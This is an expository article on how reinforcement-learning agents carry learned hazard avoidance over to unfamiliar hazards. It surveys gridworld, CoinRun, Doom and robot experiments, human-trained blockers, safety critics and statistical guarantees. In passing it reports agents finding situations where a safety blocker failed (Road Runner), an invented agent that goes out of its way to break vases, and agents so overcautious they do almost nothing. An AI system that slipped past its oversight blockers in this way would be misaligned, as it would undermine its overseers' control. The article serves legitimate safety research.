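# Transfer of learned hazard avoidance to novel hazards in reinforcement learning

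## What an agent can learn from a penalised hazard

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. When the designers subtract reward each time the agent touches something harmful, the agent usually learns to avoid it. A hazard is any state, object or action that leads to harm as the experimenters define it. Research on the transfer of hazard avoidance concerns how the agent responds to hazards that were absent from training, such as lava in a room it has not entered before, or a hot surface that does not glow. The agent may avoid the new hazard, walk into it, or avoid harmless things that resemble the old one. The penalty does little to determine which of these happens, because it is a single number and does not indicate which features of the situation caused the harm.

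### Reward, value and cost

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment (a game, a simulator or a physical room) then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode, one run from start to finish. Many methods also discount later rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a reward of 1.0 that is 15 steps away counts for only 0.86 with a discount factor of 0.99. Discounting also shrinks penalties, so a harm that follows long after the action that caused it has less influence on the agent's choice.

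Most arguments about learned caution rely on the value function Q(s,a). *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A value-based agent estimates Q for each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore weighs a penalty against the reward to be gained. If touching a hazard carries a penalty of 1 and the route across it gains 0.3, going round is better. If the route gains 1.5, an agent that has learned correctly will cross.

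A penalised harm is one that lowered the agent's reward, or raised a separate cost signal, during training. An unpenalised harm changed neither. A penalty doesn't require a negative reward. In Amidar, the Pac-Man-like game that Witty and colleagues studied, no reward is negative, but contact with an enemy ends the episode, so the agent loses the chance to collect more reward.

The separate cost signal is part of a variant of the problem called the constrained Markov decision process. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes it, the environment returns one or more costs alongside the reward, and the agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping each cumulative cost within a fixed limit. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on training methods of this kind, uses two value functions of the same form, one that sums expected rewards and one that sums expected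 costs. Because the costs are separate, extra reward cannot make up for exceeding a limit. This helps much less with novel hazards, because the agent still has to estimate the cost of things it never touched from the things it did touch, and neither function includes a harm to which nobody assigned a cost.

### How a value reaches states the agent never met

The simplest way to store Q is a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Because a table doesn't generalise between entries, those for a hazard in an unvisited state keep their initial values, however many similar hazards the agent has touched elsewhere.

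Practical systems replace the table with function approximation, which calculates values from a formula with adjustable weights. *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the linear case, in which the value of a state is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. A neural network first computes its own features in its inner layers. In both cases, correcting the value of one state changes the values of all the states that share features with it. A network thus gives similar values to inputs that it represents as similar, so a penalty for one also lowers the values of the others.

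Whether two states are similar depends here on how the network represents them, which need not match a person's judgement. When Witty and colleagues filled in a single line segment of the Amidar board before play began, the agent's total reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change left it slightly closer to finishing the level. Performance was worst on test states where the activity of the network's last layer was furthest from its activity on training states. They also found that the network always overestimated the value of states outside its usual path. This result comes from one game and may not be general, but it matters for hazards because an agent that overvalues unfamiliar states will be too ready to enter them.

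### Penalty-predicting features and harm features

An agent's learned caution can depend on two kinds of feature. Penalty-predicting features are observable features that occurred together with the penalty in training, such as the colour red. Harm features are the properties that make an event harmful, such as the heat of a surface or the removal of a support from under a heavy object. The two may overlap, since an observable harm feature will often predict the penalty too. Training cannot attach a weight directly to a harm feature that the agent cannot observe, such as temperature when its only sensor is a camera.

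Training environments often tie the two kinds together unintentionally. In the small grid maps of *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019), the lava is the only red cell and the only one with a penalty of 1. "Avoid red" and "avoid lava" describe the same behaviour on every such map, so an agent has no reason to favour one over the other based on rewards alone.

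### Five ways for a hazard to be new

Zero-shot transfer means using an agent in a new setting without further training there. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this is a class of problems and that researchers should specify which one they are working on. In their example of a self-driving car, a new city changes the situations the car starts in, different weather or lighting changes what its sensors record, a different road surface changes how it responds to the controls, and a new destination changes what earns reward. A similar division for hazards gives five cases, which the table illustrates with an imaginary kitchen robot whose designers penalised it for touching a glowing red hotplate.

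| What is new at test | What stays as it was | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The place | The hazard's look, its mechanism, the task | The same hotplate in a kitchen with another floor plan |
| The task | The hazard's look and mechanism | A robot that learned to fetch cups must now wipe the worktop around the hotplate |
| The look | The mechanism | A black hob that is hot without glowing |
| The causal arrangement | The separate objects | Lifting a pan lets the cloth that hung over it drop onto the hotplate |
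| Nothing, necessarily: the harm was unpriced | Possibly everything | A vase that the robot knocks over on its shortest route, at no loss of reward |

A causally similar hazard, such as the black hob, does harm by the same mechanism as a trained one, whatever it looks like. A visually similar hazard, such as a red puddle of paint stripper, looks like a trained one but may do harm in some other way. Harmless lookalikes are also worth testing, because a robot that avoids a red plastic plate has plainly learned something about the colour red.

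Passing one of the five tests does not show that a robot would pass another. A robot that recognises hotplates only by colour will pass in a new kitchen or on a new task, because the hotplate is still red. Only a change in the hotplate's appearance tests whether the robot has learned to avoid heat or just the colour. With the cloth and the pan, the robot may value every object in the scene correctly and still fail to predict the effects of its action. Even a robot that had learned its reward perfectly would fail the vase test, since the reward for breaking the vase is zero.

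A robot that treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous will stay off the black hob, but it will also stand still in a strange kitchen. Kirk and colleagues make the general point that better generalisation in some settings could mean worse generalisation in others.

The most common kind of test mostly covers the first case. It uses a procedurally generated environment, in which a program builds the levels, so the agent can be tested on levels it never trained on. In Procgen, a suite of these games, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range. Kirk and colleagues object that purely procedural generation limits how precise the research can be, and they recommend combining it with factors that experimenters can vary at will. The objection is a serious one for hazards, because if the generator always colours lava red, adding new levels will not show whether an agent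 avoids lava or anything red.

### A worked example with red and damaging tiles

A small invented example shows how training can divide a penalty between two features. An agent walks on tiles, and its value model takes two inputs for each tile, redness and damage. Every hazard in training is both red and damaging, with features (1, 1), and stepping on it costs 1. Ordinary floor has features (0, 0) and costs nothing. The model is linear:

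value = (redness weight × redness) + (damage weight × damage)

The model predicts zero for floor tiles whatever its weights, so these tiles don't constrain it. The hazards require only that the two weights, for redness and damage, add up to −1. Weights of (−1, 0) penalise only redness, (0, −1) penalise only damage, and (−0.5, −0.5) penalise both equally. Weights of (−2, +1) would give damage without redness a positive value. All four pairs fit the training data without error.

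The training method determines which of the equally good solutions the agent learns. In *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, Lafon and Thomas (2024) prove this for linear least squares with more weights than independent examples. Gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error, then converges to the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, provided that it starts from zero and the steps are small enough. With one kind of hazard, this solution is the hazard's feature vector multiplied by the target value and divided by the vector's squared length. For (1, 1) the squared length is 2, so the penalty is split evenly between the two features, with a weight of −0.5 each. A damaging tile that is not red therefore gets a value of −0.5, half of what it should be, and a harmless red tile also gets −0.5.

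Redness may be on a larger scale than damage, for example if colour fills many pixels of an image and the signs of damage fill only a few. If the hazard's features are then (3, 1), their squared length is 10 and the weights are −0.3 and −0.1. The trained hazard still comes out at exactly −1 (3 × −0.3 + 1 × −0.1), but redness now accounts for 0.9 of the penalty and damage for 0.1, because each feature's share is proportional to the square of its size.

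Suppose next that a shortcut across the tile is worth 0.3 and going around it is worth 0. The agent crosses if the tile's value plus 0.3 is above zero.

| Tile | Value, equal scales | With shortcut | Value, redness scaled to 3 | With shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and damaging (trained) | −1.0 | −0.7: avoids | −1.0 | −0.7: avoids |
| Damaging, not red | −0.5 | −0.2: avoids | −0.1 | +0.2: crosses |
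| Red, harmless | −0.5 | −0.2: avoids | −0.9 | −0.6: avoids |

With equal scales, the agent avoids the new hazard, but with only half the caution it should have. With redness scaled up, it steps onto the damaging tile, expecting a gain of 0.2. If the penalty for damage is still 1, it loses 0.7. It also forgoes 0.3 by going around a harmless red tile. What an experimenter would see depends on the shortcut's reward. If the reward were 0.05, the second agent would also avoid the damaging tile, and the experimenter would record a successful transfer of caution, even though a slightly better shortcut would lead the agent onto the tile.

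The problem arose because redness and damage always occurred together in training, so adding a single harmless red tile with a value of zero fixes it. The only weights that then fit are zero for redness and −1 for damage, on either scale.

### A harm that never cost anything

A third feature, breakage, can mark tiles where the agent would smash something fragile. Breakage carries no penalty, and these tiles are neither red nor damaging in the earlier sense, so they share no feature with the penalised hazards. If no such tile appeared in training, the breakage weight never changes. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) states the general result that gradient descent starting within the span of the training inputs stays within it, so a breakage weight that starts at zero stays at zero. If fragile tiles did appear, without a penalty, the weight ends at zero because the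 data give them a value of zero. In either case, the agent takes the shortcut worth 0.3 across the fragile tile, and it would take one worth 0.01. Further training on the same rewards would not change this.

The condition that no feature is shared matters because a shared colour can change the value the agent assigns to vases. If the features have equal scales, a red vase that the agent has never met would get −0.5 from its colour, which makes the agent usefully but accidentally cautious. But if red vases were common in training and carried no penalty when broken, the smallest-weight fit would offset the negative weight on redness with a positive weight on breakage. The weights would be −1/3 for redness, −2/3 for damage and +1/3 for breakage. Breaking a vase of any other colour would then have a value of +1/3, so the agent would make a detour to smash it.

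### Deep networks, exploration and pretraining

Deep networks do not receive redness and damage as separate, labelled inputs, and the smallest-weight theorem does not carry over to them as it stands. The nearest evidence comes from image classification, where researchers distinguish shortcut features from core features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. They varied the two independently in artificial data sets. When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied on the more available one. With the shortcut amplified 64-fold, networks relied on it too heavily even though it was right only 85 per cent of the time, and deeper networks did so more. The result held for ResNet-18,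 a standard image network, when availability was the size of a coloured shape in the picture.

Linear models, however, were nearly free of this bias. This only seems to conflict with the tile example, because the data differ. Hermann and colleagues let their two features disagree in some examples, which is enough for a linear model to weigh them properly, as the single harmless red tile was. Their nonlinear networks stayed biased despite the disagreements, so an occasional counterexample may help deep agents less than the tile example suggests.

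How often each kind of hazard occurs matters too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that linear networks learn features from larger clusters of training data faster and still give them more weight after training. As a rough illustration, if two unrelated clusters of equal strength hold 90 and 10 per cent of the data, and the average variance within clusters is 1, their formula gives weights of about 0.47 and 0.09. Both weights approach 1 as the variance shrinks towards zero. So in noisy data an agent could end up with little caution about a rare type of hazard, even if each contact with it was penalised as heavily as contact with the common type. Lim and colleagues report the same tendencies in experiments with nonlinear networks, including ResNet-18, but their work, like that of Hermann and colleagues, concerns classifiers that learn from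 a fixed set of labelled examples.

A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own examples, so once it has learned to avoid red tiles, it will seldom come across the harmless red tile that would correct its weights. If it instead underestimates the danger of a tile, it keeps stepping on it and being penalised, so training corrects the mistake, though only after some harm. Neither correction is possible in a zero-shot test. Wider experience during training seems to help. When Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random actions, the agent collected nearly twice as much reward as the ordinary agent in most of the unfamiliar situations they tried, and outperformed it in all of them. Longer training slightly reduced performance in those situations.

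Finally, pretraining removes the assumption that weights start at zero. A pretrained network already has features and already treats some inputs as similar. This could make the signs of damage more available, but Hermann and colleagues found that image backgrounds also influenced networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The starting weights matter most for harms that carry no penalty. In the linear model, a feature's weight keeps its initial value if training never updates it, so any caution the agent shows about such a harm must come from pretraining.

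## Known lava in unseen gridworld and CoinRun levels

The mildest kind of novelty is a familiar hazard in an unfamiliar place. In 2019, Kenton and colleagues trained agents on a limited number of levels, then tested them on new ones with the same lava, goal and rules but a different layout. They asked whether the agents would at least avoid dangers they had already met, even if they didn't play the new levels perfectly. The test can show whether learned caution survives a change of layout, and an agent that fails it has little chance of avoiding hazards that look or work differently. Because the lava always looked the same, the test cannot show whether an agent learned to recognize features of harm or only features that predict a penalty.

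### Lava on a five-by-five grid

Each level was a 5 × 5 grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. Reaching the goal earned +1 and stepping on the lava earned −1, and either one ended the episode. If the agent did neither within 50 steps, the episode ended with a reward of zero. Kenton and colleagues counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe. Because an agent could avoid every catastrophe by never moving, they measured the share of test levels solved as well as the share that ended in lava. The agent saw the whole map in one version, while in the other it saw only the 3 × 3 area around it and uncovered the rest by moving.

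The standard agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes a picture of the grid as input and outputs an estimate of Q for each action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next state. A step onto lava has no next state, so its estimate moves towards −1. During training the agent sometimes acted at random, at a rate that fell to 5 per cent. At test it always took the action with the highest estimate and learned nothing further. Training lasted a million episodes, on between 1 and 1,000 levels.

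The DQN played its training levels almost perfectly, but even with 1,000 of them it did not reliably avoid the lava on new levels, even though the lava was a single bright red cell that it had touched many times in training. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended in the lava instead of running out of time. The plots of catastrophes have scales marked up to 9 or 12 per cent, so even the worst agents probably hit the lava on no more than about one test level in eight.

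The network's design is a likely explanation. The DQN received the pixels as one long list and passed them through fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weights. Redness in the top left corner and redness in the centre are therefore separate features, and a penalty for one does not automatically lower the value of the other. The network has to learn from examples that lava is bad in each position, and that it matters only when the agent is about to step on it. Hiding part of the map made the levels harder to solve but left the rate of catastrophes about the same. The agent could always see the cells next to it, so it probably wasn't failing because it saw the lava too late.

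### Averaging nine networks

One remedy was to combine the outputs of several networks, known as an ensemble. Kenton and colleagues trained nine DQNs separately from different random starting weights. At each test step, the agent averaged the nine networks' value estimates for each action and took the action with the highest average. In one unseen level, moving left led into the lava. One network gave that move its highest value and would have made it if acting alone, but a different action had the highest average.

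How much averaging helps depends on whether the networks make the same mistakes. If each network's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of nine has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/9)

If the networks' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), averaging shrinks the typical error to a third of its size. With ρ = 0.5 the error shrinks only to about three quarters, and with ρ = 1 it does not shrink at all. The nine networks differed in their starting weights and in the random events of training, so averaging could remove mistakes caused by these differences. It did reduce catastrophes in the gridworld. It would help much less with mistakes that the training levels encourage. For example, if all nine networks had learned to rely on redness, they would all fail to avoid a damaging cell of another colour.

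### A classifier that blocks moves

The other main remedy was a blocking classifier, a separate network that checks each action before the agent takes it. Kenton and colleagues stored every state-action pair from the DQN's training, labeled by whether a catastrophe immediately followed. They then trained the classifier on this data to estimate the probability that an action would be catastrophic. At test time, if the probability for the agent's preferred action exceeded a threshold (0.5 in their example), the classifier blocked it and checked the agent's next choice. If the classifier blocked every action, the episode ended.

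The classifier learned from the same experience as the DQN but had an easier problem, because it only had to predict whether the next step was dangerous. A Q-value also has to account for everything the agent might gain afterwards. Agents that used the classifier as a blocker had fewer catastrophes than plain DQNs, but with more than 100 training levels they also solved fewer test levels, possibly because the classifier rejected safe moves too often.

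If a classifier wrongly rejects 5 per cent of safe moves, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of wrongly rejecting at least one move on a six-move route. One rejection may only cause a detour. But an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation will meet the same rejection whenever it returns to that cell, and it may circle until time runs out.

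Kenton and colleagues argue that avoiding catastrophes would matter much more in a real setting than doing well on most levels. That is reasonable where stopping is harmless, as it was on their grid, but less so for a car on a motorway. The two remedies did not eliminate catastrophes, either separately or together.

### Blocking learned from a person

The blocker was a variation on earlier work in which a human provided the labels. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe during training. A penalty alone cannot achieve this, because the agent learns from it only after making the mistake or a similar one.

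In their scheme, a person watched a slowed-down Atari game for 4.5 hours and could replace any dangerous action with a safe one before it took effect. Each time this happened, the agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward. A neural network learned to imitate the person's decisions, with its threshold set to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even though this caused some false alarms. The network then took over from the person and checked the agent's actions for the rest of training.

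The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the agent found situations in which the blocker failed.

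Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but were not blocked after the person stopped overseeing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in an episode, but these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. They attribute this in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on other things makes a network lose something it had learned. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops getting examples of the penalty, so it gradually becomes less cautious and enters the zone again. A penalty may therefore fail to produce lasting caution even in a game that never changes.

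The human-trained blocker was practical only for catastrophes that the agent could prevent by changing its action just beforehand. Saunders and colleagues call these catastrophes locally avoidable and used only this kind. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The gridworld blocker has the same limitation, since it checks only whether the next move is dangerous. Avoiding delayed harm requires predicting further ahead, for example with a safety critic, which estimates how likely an action is to lead to a later failure.

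Human time was the other limit, as Saunders and colleagues calculated that their implementation would need years of oversight for some other Atari games. More recent work tries to automate more of the supervisor's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned intervention agent decides when to step in, which corrective action to take and when to return control, and a human can still take over if needed. The intervention agent keeps learning alongside the agent it supervises, so it can adjust as that agent reaches new situations. A blocker trained only once can't adjust this way, though Saunders and colleagues suggested further rounds of human oversight to update it. Continued learning doesn't help when an agent first encounters a new level, and the zero-shot test measures performance at that point.

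### Delayed harm in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with procedurally generated levels in which the agent must run and jump to a coin. Kenton and colleagues used a version with lava as the only danger. They trained groups of five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and tested them on levels they had not seen.

These agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A PPO agent has two outputs, a probability for each action and an estimate of how much reward to expect from the current state. After a batch of play, the algorithm compares how well each action turned out with that estimate. The difference is the advantage, A. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but it limits the size of each change. If r is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

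min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps r within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, an action that turned out well brings no further gain in this objective once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. This stops a single lucky batch from changing the policy too much.

Combining the five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the delay between action and harm was the cause. In the gridworld, the fatal action is the step onto the lava, and the agent can identify it from the colour of one neighbouring cell. In CoinRun, the agent may jump several steps before it lands in the lava, and it may be able to do little once it is in the air. To recognise a bad jump, it has to combine its speed, the width of the gap and where it will land, and this combination differs from level to level. Discounting is unlikely to be the cause, since a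 penalty ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight with a discount factor of 0.99.

The delay between an action and its outcome in CoinRun may also make it harder to combine agents. If one agent would clear a gap by jumping early and another by jumping late, an agent that follows the average of their outputs at every step may jump at a time that works for neither plan. Averaging is easier in the gridworld, where the outputs concern a single step.

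The suspicion is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of delay. The CoinRun and gridworld experiments also differed in their images, controls, learning algorithm, ensemble size and numbers of training levels. A gridworld in which the agent slid several cells across ice before reaching the lava would introduce delay with far fewer other changes.

Kenton and colleagues did collect some further evidence, by asking whether the ensemble could predict catastrophes that it failed to prevent. For each state they calculated a score

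U = α × mean + β × standard deviation

from the five agents' value estimates. The mean shows how well the agents expect to do on average, and the standard deviation how much they disagree. For a high score to signal danger, α has to be negative and β positive, because low expectations and strong disagreement are both warning signs. The researchers tested whether U could predict a catastrophe within the next step or within the next ten. They measured this by the area under a curve of correct against false alarms, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen state before a catastrophe scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

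The ensemble's uncertainty helped predict a catastrophe within a few steps. This is evidence against the strongest version of the suspicion, that the agents had learned nothing about approaching harm that carried over to new levels. Their estimates contained some warning, but combining their choices of action did not make use of it. The result is compatible with the weaker version, that harm is harder to foresee the further away it is, but this is difficult to test by comparing the two horizons. A prediction ten steps ahead could be worse even if the agent understood jumps perfectly, because it also depends on actions the agent has not yet chosen, and a prediction one step ahead may be accurate only because the agent is already falling.

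Kenton and colleagues proposed using such a warning to request human help. The rate of false alarms matters as much here as it did for the blocker. Suppose, for example, that 1 state in 100 comes shortly before a catastrophe, and that an alarm goes off in 80 per cent of these states and in 10 per cent of safe ones. Only about 7 per cent of the alarms would then be genuine. A warning one step before the lava would also leave the person too little time to act.

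An agent can also act on the disagreement directly. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes a method that chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome under a learned probabilistic model. If five predictions for a jump are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, their average is 0.6, which is higher than the 0.2 that all five predict for a detour. The worst case for the jump is −1, so a pessimistic agent takes the detour. The method helped agents adapt to a driving environment with varying vehicle sizes, but this was not a zero-shot test because the method learns in the new environment. Pessimism also doesn't help with a danger that every prediction misses.

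### Lava, acid and poison in Doom

Benchmarks have since become much more visually complex. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) introduced six tasks built on the video game Doom, each with three difficulty levels. The agent sees the world in the first person and receives costs separately from rewards. In one task, it collects items on platforms surrounded by lava. Other tasks involve poisonous items, long falls, explosions and bystanders the agent must not harm.

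HASARD tests agents on the same types of hazard they trained on. Items, lava and units appear in random places in each episode, but the baseline agents train and are scored on the same difficulty level of the same task, and the main results average the last data points of training. In this respect the test is less strict than that of Kenton and colleagues, who used separate levels for training and testing. HASARD measures how well an agent can trade reward against a known cost. On the easiest lava level, ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, earned a reward of 51.64 with a cost of 172.93, while the best of the safety methods earned 45.23 with a cost of 50.53.

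When Tomilin and colleagues ended the episode at any contact with lava, agents became too cautious, much as the blocked agents had on the grid. PPO still scored 15.47, but two methods that took costs into account scored only 0.65 and 1.15 because they learned to do almost nothing. These agents became cautious during training, without encountering an unfamiliar level.

The difficulty levels could support a test of new hazards. In a task about carrying weapons, pits of acid appear only on the hardest level, but an agent trained on the easier levels would have no reason to avoid them, because the costs there come from carrying too much. A better test might train an agent on the lava of another task and then test it on the acid of the weapons task, since both harm an agent that enters them but look different. Tomilin and colleagues point out that all six tasks can share one full set of controls,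 which would make this possible, but they leave transfer between tasks to future work. They trained agents on the three levels in turn, which nearly tripled the reward on the hardest level of the poison task. Those agents also trained on the hardest level before their final score, so the result shows that easier levels help learning, but not how an agent responds to a hazard it has never met.

Some of the benchmark's hazards would be poorly suited to such a test. The items that incur a cost in the poison task include an armour bonus, which is the item that earns a reward in the lava task. This difference comes only from the values the designers assigned, so an agent can learn it only by associating the item's appearance in a particular task with a cost or reward. Caution about lava or a long fall could in principle rest on something more general, because both reduce the agent's health in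 the game.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Experiments on test levels measure how often an agent fails on those levels, and some researchers have tried to turn such observations into guarantees. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, run a trained agent many times, label each run as safe or unsafe, and calculate bounds on the probability that the agent will break a safety constraint. They also fit two boundaries, one strict and one generous, around the situations from which the agent tends to stay safe. The evidence is unclear for situations between the two boundaries, so they train the agent further from starting points likely to lead there and then recalculate the bounds.

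The calculation takes into account how many runs there were and how many failed. If k of N runs break the constraint and the boundary has p adjustable parameters, let m = k + p − 1. The smallest violation probability that the formula allows is

ε = (m + √(2m × ln(1/δ))) / N

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Prashant and Easwaran used 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001. With an invented boundary of 11 parameters and no failures at all, ε comes to about 2.2 per cent. With 50 failures it is about 8.9 per cent, well above the observed 5 per cent. The margin allows for the chance that the sampled runs were luckier than usual, and for the freedom to fit the boundary to them.

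For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the bounds narrowed from 11 and 41 per cent to 9 and 18 per cent after the additional training. For CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, they narrowed from 21 and 48 per cent to 10 and 15 per cent. The guarantees are much more precise but still allow frequent failures.

They also depend on the sampled runs being representative of those the agent will have in use. They cover new draws from the same distribution, such as another random arrangement of the same lava, and even a rare hazard, as long as it stays rare. A hazard that occurs in one run in 5,000 will be absent from 1,000 sampled runs about 82 per cent of the time. The bound can still be valid, because the hazard adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the total risk. But if the agent moves to a place where every run contains that hazard, the bound no longer applies.

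Searching for unclear situations does not remove this restriction. Prashant and Easwaran generate these situations with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and can turn nearby numbers back into similar images. They trained it on images of situations the agent had already encountered, and they use it to find new situations that share observable features with known unsafe ones. This could plausibly produce lava in an unusual position. It is much less likely to produce a hazard that works the same way but looks different, because similarity here depends on appearance.

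*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) pairs a policy that pursues the task with a backup policy that keeps the robot safe, and gives probabilistic guarantees for environments the robot has not seen. These environments are new in the same sense as the test levels of Kenton and colleagues, because the guarantees require them to come from the same distribution as the environments used to establish the guarantees. A guarantee established in randomly furnished rooms therefore does not cover a room with a kind of hazard that the random furnishing never included.

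## Known hazards during new tasks in Safety Gym and robot simulations

A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage, and a real one can make its early mistakes at low speed. Researchers studying safe transfer use such settings to teach an agent what is dangerous, then have it apply that knowledge to a task where failures matter. This second task gives the agent a new goal, whereas in the lava experiments it kept its goal and met a new layout. The agent usually keeps learning during the second task, which means trying unfamiliar actions, so researchers count failures throughout this training period as well as judging the final behaviour.

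An ordinary Q-value is hard to reuse in a new task because it mixes danger with the old goal. A step towards a pit may have a low value because of the pit, or only because the old goal lay the other way. Most of the methods below therefore store what the agent has learned about danger separately from what it has learned about reward.

### A critic that estimates later failure

Unlike the blocking classifier in the gridworld, a safety critic takes failures beyond the next step into account. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one from very little information. The designers supply only an indicator I(s), which is 1 if the robot has failed in state s and 0 otherwise. It is easy to tell that a robot has fallen over, but much harder to list every movement that would make it fall. The critic learns the second from the first through a recursive formula:

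Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

s′ and a′ are the next state and action, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor. If the robot has failed, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the average estimate for the next step, multiplied by γ. Repeating this calculation over many recorded steps during training raises the estimates for the steps just before a fall, then for the earlier actions that caused it.

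The discount factor γ limits how many steps before a failure the critic can block an action. Srinivasan and colleagues used a default γ of 0.7 and blocked actions with values above a default threshold of 0.1. An action that makes failure certain k steps later has a value of 0.7ᵏ, so the critic blocks an action that makes a fall certain in six steps (0.118) but allows one that makes it certain in seven (0.082). This does no harm if a safe action is still available a step later, as it probably is for a robot that has begun to lean, but it would matter for a robot on a long slope with no way off.

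The critic masks the policy by setting the probability of any action with a failure estimate above the threshold to zero and scaling up the rest. Suppose that three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and failure estimates of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.1, the first action is ruled out and the other two get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A robot's movements vary continuously, so the program samples several candidate actions, discards those above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest failure estimate. These fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

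Training has two phases. In pretraining, the policy and the critic learn together on an easier task where failures are acceptable. The critic needs examples of failure, but data from the early, random policy would make it overestimate risk, because even a careful action looks dangerous if reckless ones follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic mainly on recent behaviour that it had already filtered, and favoured actions just under the threshold so that it learned the boundary. In fine-tuning, the policy learns the new task with the mask in place, and its objective includes a term that discourages proposing actions the mask would reject.

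### Falls and drops while learning a new task

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits while random noise disturbed its movements. It could take a narrow bridge between the pits or a longer route around them. With the critic, it fell into the lava about 1 per cent of the time during fine-tuning.

The second simulation used Minitaur, a four-legged robot that learned to move at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning the faster gait. With soft actor-critic (SAC), the same learning algorithm without the safety critic, it fell about three times as often. The method also worked when the speed stayed the same but the friction of the robot's feet rose by 25 per cent.

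In the third, a five-fingered robot hand learned to give a cube a quarter turn and then had to turn it an eighth further. The hand dropped the cube least often with the critic, but plain SAC was better at the rotation. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the safety policy as overly cautious here. One possible reason is that the larger turn required grips that had usually ended in a drop during pretraining, when the hand was less skilled.

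The threshold also affects the agent's route. In the first simulation, the agent went round the lava with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. An agent that crosses the bridge may therefore have learned as much about lava as one that goes round it, and differ only in how much risk its designers allow.

In all these tests, the failure was the same event before and after the task changed. For example, the indicator that detects falls in the original task also detects a fall at 0.4 metres per second. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the failure probability stays below the threshold throughout fine-tuning, but the proof assumes that the critic is accurate and that the pretraining data cover every state and action that arises during fine-tuning. They did not rely on these assumptions in the experiments. A new kind of hazard would violate the second assumption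 almost by definition. If Minitaur had never walked on ice, the critic would still estimate the risk of stepping onto it, but the proof would not guarantee that the estimate was accurate. Srinivasan and colleagues leave such unfamiliar inputs to future work.

### An instinct network in Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released for research on safe exploration. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) uses three of them. The agent has to reach a green cylinder in Goal, press the correct one of four buttons in Buttons, and move a box to a target in Push. The hazards are flat circular zones that the agent can cross, but it is penalized for every step it spends inside one.

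Their agent consists of two networks. The policy network proposes an action. The instinct network receives the same observation together with the proposal, and outputs an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1. The agent then carries out a mixture:

final action = m × policy's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action

If the policy outputs a forward movement of 0.1, the instinct outputs a backward movement of 0.1, and m is 0.2, the agent moves back at 0.06. The instinct can therefore steer the agent away from a hazard, whereas a mask can only reject the policy's action.

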